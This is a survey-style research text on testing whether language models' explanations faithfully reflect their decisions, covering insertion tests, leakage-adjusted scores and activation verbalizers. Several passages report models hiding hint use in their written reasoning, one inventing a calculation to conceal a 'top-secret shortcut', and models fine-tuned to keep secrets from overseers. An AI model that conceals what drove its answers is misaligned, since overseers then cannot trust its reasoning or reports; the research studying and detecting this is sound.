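The scorer that received all the explanations in one text was almost as accurate without them. The accuracy of the version in the middle row fell to the level of guessing without explanations, but this does not show that it is better. Its design guarantees the drop, because without an explanation it gets the same input for every label and cannot tell them apart. The last column shows that it lost almost no accuracy when its explanations were about entirely different sentences. It used them mainly to identify the label, as Kumar and Talukdar had feared.

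Training against mismatched explanations removed this shortcut. This is unsurprising, because the training used the same kind of replacement as the test. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that the scorer may have learned other shortcuts. Their comparison still shows that removing an explanation is a poor test by itself.

### The case for a joint model

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue that explain-then-predict pipelines are also badly suited to tasks that need background knowledge. They compared a pipeline of two T5 models with a single T5 that writes the label and then the explanation. To measure how well the explanations indicate the correct label, they trained a classifier on human explanations and gave it generated ones.

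| What the classifier receives | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three choices | CoS-E, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation from the pipeline | 89.1% | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Explanation from the joint model | 90.5% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
| Human explanation | 97.7% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Human explanation and the original input | 98.7% | 90.4% | 80.8% |

The joint model's explanations point to the correct answer more often than the pipeline's, especially on the commonsense questions in CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute this to the pipeline's first network having to infer the label after being trained without labels.

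The last two rows concern a different weakness, which is that even a good human explanation often does not contain enough information to answer the question. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" explains the answer to a question about what people eating together are trying to do. A network that receives only this sentence and the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" must infer the question. The loss is small on e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

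These results are a good reason to expect joint models to perform better, but they do not show that joint models are more faithful, because the classifier's target was the correct label, which may differ from the label the model chose. On CoS-E, adding the joint model's explanation to the classifier's input lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Adding the pipeline's explanations lowered it by 12 to 13 points, while adding human explanations raised it by 19 to 21.

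### Whether the label and the explanation depend on the same things

A joint model that answers first cannot base its label on the explanation, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for a weaker connection by checking whether damage affected the label and the explanation in similar ways.

They added random noise to the word vectors and increased it step by step. If the noise ruined the labels but not the explanations, or the reverse, the two could not be closely connected inside the model. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, both withstood noise with a variance of 15 but had broken down at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason at a variance of 15. At 20, it produced no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

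Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested whether the same words influence the label and the explanation. They used gradients to find the most influential words for each, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model and measured how much its labels and explanations worsened. Hiding the words that mattered for the label harmed the explanations more than hiding random words did, and hiding those that mattered for the explanation likewise harmed the labels.

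T5 passed both tests on all the datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the two properties necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, with good reason. Enough noise in the word vectors would disrupt any two outputs of one network, even unrelated ones. The words "smiling" and "frowning" help the model both choose "contradiction" and write a plausible reason, so they can matter for both outputs even if the model did not use that reason. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also find the thresholds for a similar response too loose.

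### Inserting a word that changes the answer

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) designed a stricter test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word or short phrase into the input. If this changes the model's label, the insertion was a reason for the new label, so the new explanation should mention it.

One of their premises describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument. The hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" gets the label "neutral". When the hypothesis becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changes to "contradiction", which is reasonable since the suit is black. But the generated explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

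Atanasova and colleagues looked for such cases by training a T5 model to suggest insertions and by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four designs built from T5, which differed in whether the explanation depended on a given label and whether one model both predicted the label and explained it. The table shows the range across the four designs. In the ComVE dataset, the model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense.

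| Dataset | Examples where an insertion changed the label | Examples where it also went unmentioned |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% |

These percentages show how often the program found at least one failure when it tried up to 32 insertions on each example, so they do not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in normal use. An insertion can also make the model rely on another part of the input, and an explanation that cites that part could be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this.

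No design was consistently the most faithful. Models that wrote an explanation before the label was fixed often did slightly worse than those that wrote one for a given label, which is further evidence against judging faithfulness by the order alone.

Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation were sufficient, by giving the model only those reasons and checking whether it predicted the same label. For one neutral pair, the explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". The program made "People are talking" the new premise and "They are having a chat" the new hypothesis. The model then predicted "entailment", which contradicted its explanation.

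On e-SNLI, this works only for explanations that fit a known template and contain two complete sentences, and 39% to 45% of them did. The label changed for about a fifth of those. On ComVE, where every explanation was usable, the label changed for 23% to 40%, depending on the design.

### Mentioning the words that matter, and leaving out the rest

Siegel and colleagues point out two problems with the insertion test. A model can pass it perfectly by copying its entire input into every explanation. The test also counts an inserted word as mattering only if the predicted label flips, so a change in a label's probability from 49% to 51% counts, but a change from 1% to 49% does not.

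Their version measures how far an insertion shifts the probabilities, using the total variation distance (TVD) from the attention experiments. It then calculates the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word:

$$\mathrm{CCT}=\frac{\bar d_M-\bar d_{N}}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_M\,n_N}{(n_M+n_N)^2}}$$

Here $\bar d_M$ is the average shift for the $n_M$ insertions that the explanations mention, $\bar d_N$ is the average for the $n_N$ that they omit, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the shifts. Suppose four inserted words shift the probabilities by 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 0.96 if the explanations mention only the words with shifts of 0.7 and 0.5, and 0.19 if they mention only the word with a shift of 0.7 and one with a shift of 0.1. Mentioning every inserted word doesn't raise the score, because the mentions then don't show which words mattered.

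Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2, a family of language models, with 20 worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. ECQA is a set of commonsense questions with longer explanations than those in CoS-E.

| Measure | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive insertions left unmentioned, label first | 29.3% | 24.1% | 70.0% |
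| Correlation, label first | 0.411 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| Correlation, explanation first | 0.304 | 0.038 | 0.238 |

The correlation shows that the ECQA explanations mention decisive words mainly because they mention most words, which is why the older measure ranks them as the most faithful of the three. The e-SNLI explanations do carry some information about which words mattered, and those from the largest model carry more than those from the smaller ones. As in the earlier experiments, neither order is better in every case.

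The program only searches for the inserted word and does not check the reasoning around it. In one example, inserting "joyous" into a sentence about horses shifts the probabilities by 0.7, and the model writes, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny". This counts as a success. The reasoning is poor, but it may well accurately describe how the model decided.

Researchers were still using the insertion test in 2025. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which a GPT model writes 20 insertions for each example so that the altered sentences make sense.

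### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these methods measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could give consistent answers and explanations while producing them through separate internal processes. It could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness, but no test based on outputs can establish that an explanation is faithful.

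They ran eight existing tests on 11 open language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Some of the tests apply to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before the answer. Turpin and colleagues had added a hint such as "Suggested answer is (A)" and counted the working as unfaithful if the model followed the hint without mentioning it. Lanham and colleagues had cut the working short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed.

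The tests gave very different results. For the smallest Llama 2 model on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% in the test that added hints to 65% in the test that inserted words. GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% on several tests only because its answers did not respond to the changes.

An explanation can be faithful in one respect and not in another, so the disagreement does not settle the argument. The models were also weak. That Llama 2 model chose the correct e-SNLI label 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, so its choices may have had little basis for an explanation to describe. Still, the results mean that a single pass rate is weak evidence about faithfulness in general.

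Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, does not need an editor to change the input text. It uses SHAP, which the recommender FIRE applied to its features, to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions, much like Wu and Mooney's score for images. On e-SNLI, for explanations written after the answer, the 11 models' average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, where 1 would mean matching contributions. The answer and the explanation thus depended on the input in largely different ways. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that CC-SHAP, too, measures consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal processing.

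The objection still applies to recent work. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) includes a test in which a model answers a question from the explanation alone, makes the fewest edits that would change the answer, and answers again from the edited text. This test can reveal an inconsistency, but passing it would not show that the original decision followed the explanation.

### Predicting the model's output from its explanation

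Another approach treats an explanation as useful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do. But an explanation can help simply by giving away the answer, a problem already familiar from e-SNLI. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a T5 model as the observer and estimated that human explanations give away the answer about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E.

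Their score, LAS, separates explanations that leak the model's output from those that don't:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{LAS}_k&=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\Big)\\
\mathrm{LAS}&=\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{LAS}_0+\mathrm{LAS}_1\right)
\end{aligned}$$

For the $i$-th example, $x_i$ is the input, $\hat y_i$ is the model's output and $\hat e_i$ is its explanation. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output from the information after the bar, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, $k_i$ is 1 if the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, and 0 otherwise, and $n_k$ is the number of examples with $k_i = k$.

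Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the output. For these 90, the observer makes 80 correct predictions without the explanations and 89 with them, a gain of 9/90, or 0.10. For the other ten, it makes 6 correct predictions without the explanations and 5 with them, a change of −0.10. The observer's overall accuracy rises from 86% to 94%, but LAS is zero because the explanations that did not leak the output made prediction harder.

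Hase and colleagues rebuilt four designs with T5. The scores are in percentage points.

| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One model, explanation written without the label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
| One model, explanation written for its label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Explanation first, then a separate label model | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| An explanation for every label, then a choice | 6.7 | 10.3 |

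Explanations written for a particular label helped the observer more than those written without one. The design in the last row, which resembles *NILE*, scored about as well as people did. The e-SNLI figures are less certain, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points for that design. BLEU had no relation to LAS.

A high score doesn't show that the explanation describes the decision. The observer predicts the output for the same input, so a relevant fact in the explanation can improve the prediction even if the model never used that fact.

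Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 examples. Their judgements about which explanations leaked the answer agreed fairly well with T5's (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation for LAS was only 0.29. In a separate study, crowd workers' ratings of explanations did not follow LAS. The best predictor of the ratings was whether the explanation leaked the answer, which is another reason to distrust ratings as a test of faithfulness.

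### A measure that ignores the giveaway

LAS cannot be calculated when every explanation leaks, because one of its groups is then empty. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an evaluator to ignore the words that leak. A small classifier first learns to predict the label from the explanations alone. Because it is too simple to learn much reasoning, it relies mostly on giveaways such as "The answer is True". Another model replaces these words with ones suited to each possible label. The evaluator then trains on all the versions, and an extra term in its loss penalises it for relying on words that vary between them.

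The score is the average gain in the log-probability of the correct answer:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_{\Phi}(y\mid x,r)-\ln p_{\Theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the explanation, $\Phi$ is the trained evaluator and $\Theta$ is a baseline that receives only the question $x$. If the explanation raises the probability of the correct answer $y$ from 0.5 to 0.6, it contributes 0.18.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation is that Norris is a person and people can ride horses.

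| Explanation | RORA | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.115 | 0.024 |
| Human facts plus the answer | 0.119 | undefined |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.131 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | undefined |

Adding the answer hardly changed the RORA score, while under LAS an empty restatement scored more than five times as high as the human facts. RORA also ranked the explanations of four language models in the same order as human raters did, with GPT-4 first. RORA is therefore good for finding explanations that add information. But it measures information about the correct answer, so an informative explanation can score well even if it is unrelated to the model's own decision.

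### Whether people answer better

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested whether explanations help people answer questions correctly. Five people answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers counted an explanation as useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right, and as not useful if the final answer was wrong. If people were right both times, the effect was unclear. The explanations came from GPT-3 and two T5 models, and the questions from StrategyQA and OBQA, a set of science questions.

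| Effect of the explanation | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Unclear | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The definition is strict because an explanation can't count as useful to someone who already knows the answer. The "not useful" group also combines people the explanation misled with people who were wrong from the start. Even so, few explanations corrected a mistake.

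A model's accuracy did not predict how useful its explanations were. On StrategyQA, the T5 model with 770 million parameters gave the most correct answers (67%), but only 15% of its explanations were useful and 44% were not. GPT-3 was right 60% of the time, and 20% of its explanations were useful and 26% were not. An explanation's similarity to a human one was also almost unrelated to its usefulness.

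An explanation can be useful in this sense even if it is false. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s. The model's explanation dated the movement to the late 1600s and Capone's birth to 1888. People changed their answer to the correct "yes", presumably because, by those dates, the works would have existed in Capone's lifetime.

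Joshi and colleagues then gave people related questions along with the original explanation. Explanations from the useful group improved their answers to the new questions, while explanations from the other group often made them worse. The researchers turned this effect into a score, using language models in place of people, and used the score as a reward to train the 770-million-parameter T5. Training with this reward raised the share of useful explanations from 15% to 17% and lowered the share of unhelpful ones from 44% to 40%, but accuracy fell by two points.

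### Hints that reasoning models leave out

The models in these experiments are now old. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used hints to test the written reasoning of newer models. One hint stated that a Stanford professor had indicated answer (A). The models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning.

The switch shows that the hint had an effect, so the result is good evidence that written working can be incomplete. Discussing Turpin's earlier version of the test, Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that a model may not be able to detect a hint's influence, in which case it can't be expected to mention it. Even then, someone relying on the working to find out why the model answered as it did would not learn about the hint's influence.

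Other results are more favourable to reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found the written reasoning of QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than that of comparable models without reasoning training. The study used only hints about someone's opinion, on a single set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also cites work on monitorability, which is how easily a supervisor can follow what a model is doing. A model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its written reasoning omits key factors, and the difference between model families is large.

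Hint tests work only on models that follow hints, and Anthropic has reported that its newer models no longer do so, although this may not hold for every kind of hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that any test that depends on a model's mistakes has fewer to examine as models improve. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

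### Predicting how current models will answer the next question

Mayne and colleagues also used an observer, but asked it to predict a model's answer to a slightly different case after seeing the model's answer to the original one. The observer makes this prediction first without the explanation and then with it. Since the observer has the original answer both times, an explanation can't improve the prediction just by revealing that answer.

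In one task, the model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. If its answer changes when only the patient's age changes, age must have mattered, and a faithful explanation should have led the observer to expect the change. The altered cases are real entries from the same dataset that differ in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce.

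The score divides the observer's gain by the largest possible gain:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. If the explanation raises it from 80% to 87%, the score is 0.07/0.20, or 35%. A negative score would mean that the explanations misled the observer.

The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five language models served as observers. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%, or gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. This was also true when the observers received the models' reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models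 showed no clear trend, and stronger reasoning brought little improvement.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped people as well as language models predict how a model would answer altered questions. Without explanations, observers tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

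Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after receiving it. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its first choice.

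The results did not show a general pattern of models hiding socially sensitive reasons. In the income-prediction task, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education as when they did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble expressing how they used the most relevant features. Some of the errors may also be due to chance, because each model answered every case only once.

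The study is the best evidence so far that current models' explanations contain information about their decisions. But it covers only two-way choices based on short lists of features, and even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the observers' mistakes. An explanation can also help an observer by summarising the model's tendencies without describing the steps that led to the answer.

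Mayne and colleagues also tested whether explanations from outside models that had given the same answer to the same case were equally useful. The model's own explanations consistently helped the observers more, even when the outside model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation draws on information about the model that its answer does not reveal, although the experiment did not locate that information inside the network.

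## Language models trained to answer questions about activations, 2024 to 2026

WT5 and its successors merged the explanation decoder with the task model, but from 2024 researchers separated the two again. The new decoder, which they call an activation verbalizer, is a language model that receives the task model's activations instead of the input text and answers questions about them. In 2017, Barratt had already given a decoder activations from every layer of an image classifier, but that decoder learned from sentences people had written about birds. Activation verbalizers learn mostly from answers that researchers can check against the task model or its input.

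### Inserting an activation into a prompt

The layers of a Transformer all work on vectors of the same length, one per token, so a program can copy a vector from one layer and insert it at another. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (Chen and colleagues), use this to get descriptions of activations without training. The program runs the task model on a text and saves the activation of the last token at one layer. It then runs the model again on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one token's vector with the saved activation. If the text was about the Eiffel Tower, the model might continue with "Paris".

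The model has never been trained on middle-layer vectors in that position, so its output is often poor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, describes LatentQA as a way to avoid this problem, because it trains the second model to answer questions about such vectors.

### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, needed activations paired with questions whose answers they already knew. They got them by controlling what the task model was told to do:

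1. A commercial language model writes an instruction for the task model, such as to talk like a pirate, together with a question about it and the answer. One question is "What is the assistant's tone?", with the answer "Formal and professional".
2. The task model processes a conversation under the instruction, and a program saves the activations from one layer.
3. The program inserts these activations at the first layer of the decoder, a copy of the task model, in place of the vectors of ordinary tokens. The question follows as normal text.
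4. Training adjusts the decoder to make the known answer more probable.

Sometimes the saved activations cover only the user's message and the reply, so the decoder must infer the earlier instruction from its effects on those activations.

The loss is the same one used to train the LSTM decoders of 2018, but the activations and the question replace the input text and label. Unlike the e-SNLI explanations, each answer describes an instruction that the task model had actually received.

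### Activation Oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider range of questions. They kept Pan and colleagues' data and added two sources. The first consists of seven classification datasets rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. The second needs no labels. The verbalizer receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text and has to write the tokens that came before or after them. The full training set has about a million examples.

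In the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", the first three question marks are placeholders. The program adds an activation to the vector at each one:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

$h_i$ is the verbalizer's own vector at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the task model's activation, and double bars denote length. Suppose $h_i$ is (6, 8), with length 10, and $v_i$ is (4, −3), with length 5. The program rescales $v_i$ to length 10, which gives (8, −6), and adds the result to $h_i$ to get (14, 2). Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and rescaling puts them all on the same scale.

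The hardest tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one test, 20 models each hinted at a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The verbalizer had trained only on activations from the original model, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model followed an instruction that appeared in its prompt only in coded form. The verbalizer identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In two of the three secret-keeping tests, the verbalizer matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text output.

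It was still wrong about the secret word in almost four out of five cases. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their verbalizers often guess and aren't trained to express uncertainty. A user therefore can't tell whether a fluent answer is correct.

### Answering from a short list of concepts

A LatentQA decoder receives thousands of numbers for each token, and a reader has no practical way to find out which of them led to an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, placed a bottleneck between the task model and the decoder. An encoder turns each activation $a$ into a few active concepts, and the decoder receives only those:

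$$a'=W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b$ give a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. $W_{\text{emb}}$ then turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. If there were four concepts and TopK kept two, scores of 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.3 would become 0, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.

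The researchers first train the encoder and decoder together on web text. The task model, Llama-3.1-8B, processes 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. Separately, an automatic procedure collects the passages that activate each concept most strongly and describes what they have in common.

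For the second stage, Huang and colleagues used conversations in which the task model had made an assumption about the user. They trained on 78 attributes, such as marital status, and tested on gender and age. With enough web text, the decoder answered about as accurately as a LatentQA decoder that received the complete activations. In one conversation, the system message identified the user as a woman, who then asked about brain fog. The decoder received activations only from her question, and the active concepts included one described as the word "gender" in discussions of identity. In a similar example about a man, the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which would have been hard to interpret without knowing the answer.

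The test of hidden hints used questions such as "What is the 9,950th prime?", which the model could answer only when the prompt offered a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. The model usually invented a clever calculation when asked directly whether it had used a shortcut. The decoders mentioned the hint far more often. The version whose bottleneck was removed after training did best, and a LatentQA decoder did almost as well. With the bottleneck in place, the decoder had some success only after training on 72 million tokens. Every test prompt contained a hint, so the experiment doesn't show whether a decoder can distinguish a hint that the model used from one it ignored.

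The bottleneck therefore has a drawback, but it makes the decoder's answers easier to check. The decoder has only the listed concepts, the question and its own general knowledge to work from, much as Lei and colleagues' classifier had only the highlighted words. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. But the list can be long, since 16 concepts per token makes up to 320 for a 20-token message. The automatic descriptions may also miss what a concept conveys to the decoder, as the examples of "Jeff" and "Luis" suggest.

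When the task model refused harmful requests, its output usually expressed concern for the user's safety. The decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "legal or formal contexts". Huang and colleagues count this as independent support for the decoder's answer. The support is fairly weak because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and an active concept need not have affected the refusal.

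A second case has better evidence. Llama often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, and the decoder mentioned times and dates for about 30% of such questions. Date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a list of active concepts because it showed that changing the network changes its decision.

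### Training on the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments like this one to produce the training answers. They fine-tuned one model, the explainer, to answer three types of question about a task model that stays fixed:

- **What activates a feature?** A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and a token activates it strongly if the dot product of the token's activation with that direction is large. The true answer is the description, such as "city names", that best predicts which tokens activate the feature.
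- **What happens if an activation changes?** The task model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the output changes, for example to "Italy".
- **What happens if part of the input is missing?** The researchers add a hint such as "Hint: A" to a multiple-choice question, run the task model with and without it, and record both answers.

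The last two types come closest to what the faithfulness tests in the previous section were meant to measure, because the correct explanation is the measured effect of a change. Qwen3-8B was the task model for both. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the experimental result exactly.

| Question | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
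| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of the hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The researchers chose the questions so that the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half of cases. Without training, Qwen's explanations reported a change in only 8.6% of cases, and training largely corrected this. The explanations also describe only the hint's effect, as in "the answer would change to C without the hint", and not the steps that produced it.

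Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. The results for features, with Llama-3.1-8B as the task model, make this advantage harder to interpret. They use two scores, each out of 100. For the first, a language model rated how closely each description of a new feature matched the reference. The second measured how well descriptions of ordinary activations predicted the task model's behaviour.

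| Source of the description | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five settings | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse, especially on ordinary activations. Belinda Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble those of the model it explains. The 70B model needs an extra layer to convert the 8B model's activation vectors to its own size. When that layer started from random values, rather than being trained beforehand to align the two models' activations, the 70B model scored only 12.6 on ordinary activations.

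### Whether the answer comes from the activation

A verbalizer is a language model with a great deal of general knowledge. If an activation reveals only that the text was about the United States, the verbalizer can supply "dollar" from memory when asked about the currency. The answer would be correct but would not show what the task model had learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not from its input or by prompting it.

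Their simplest control gave the verbalizer's underlying model the input text and the question, but no activations. On six sets of factual questions from earlier studies, this control answered 64% correctly for Llama, the same as a LatentQA decoder, while Patchscopes scored 38%. For a second model, Ministral, the control scored 68% and LatentQA scored 61%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything beyond the input.

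The next control tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work this way. The researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. This method also averaged 64% on the six sets. Reconstructing the text would therefore be enough to explain a LatentQA decoder's score, though the result doesn't prove that the decoder does this.

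For a test that requires privileged information, they invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and fine-tuned the task model, but not the verbalizer, on their biographies. In the original version, the details fit the stereotypes that go with each name. A second version shuffles the details among the people, and a third uses made-up names and details. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six details.

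| Method | Details fit the name | Details shuffled | Everything made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no activations | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Patchscopes | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| LatentQA decoder | 33 | 4 | 0 |

The LatentQA decoder did well only when a stereotype would give the right answer. When it was given activations from the model trained on the shuffled details, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts that model had learned. Patchscopes still had some success on the shuffled version because its standard test tries every layer and counts a question as correct if any attempt contains the answer. Nearly all of that success came on questions about sports, board games and music, which have few plausible answers.

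The researchers also reversed the setup, training the verbalizer but not the task model on the made-up facts. A faithful verbalizer should then have failed. The LatentQA decoder averaged 27%, compared with 24% when both models had been trained on the facts. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list, but training the task model on the facts as well did not improve the score.

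Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this criticism by repeating the shuffled test with their own data. They gave their verbalizers activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. Training also teaches a verbalizer to give short answers of the right type, so part of the rise could come from better guessing. Researchers could measure that part by repeating the test with activations from a model that had never learned about these people.

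The secret-word test is stronger evidence that a verbalizer can retrieve something the input does not contain. Neither the prompt nor the reply included the word, and a verbalizer working from general knowledge would have little reason to say "moon". The prime-number hints were in the prompt, so that test shows only that the decoders were more likely than the task model to disclose them. Millicent Li and colleagues tested models of about 8 billion parameters and a single type of trained verbalizer, so their results don't rule out better performance from larger models or more varied training. Their results still show that each new test needs a control without activations. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, add a different check by rebuilding the activation from its description.

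### Whether a model has special access to itself

Belinda Li and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in explaining itself to privileged access to its own internals. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the advantage follows from the architecture. A copy of the task model already works with the same kind of vectors, whereas any other model must first learn to translate them. In their view, the advantage doesn't show that a model has a separate ability to monitor its own processing. The equal scores of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B fit this argument well.

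Singh and colleagues also tested models' reports about themselves, using an experiment that Lindsey had first run on Claude. Researchers add a vector for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often detected the change and rarely reported one when there was none. But they also reported injected thoughts when the prompt merely told them to be obsessed with a concept and no vector was added. They still failed to tell the two cases apart when they were given a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

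If the advantage is mostly a matter of translation, a good translator should remove it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that uses an adapter as the translator. The adapter is a small network, trained for one layer of one task model, that converts each activation into vectors that another model, the decoder, can use as input. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reconstruct the input text, and then both train together on questions about the text. The table gives BERTScores for answers about activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

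| Verbalizer | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with adapter | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B with adapter | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-14B with adapter | 0.388 |
| LatentQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.370 |
| Activation Oracle, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.362 |
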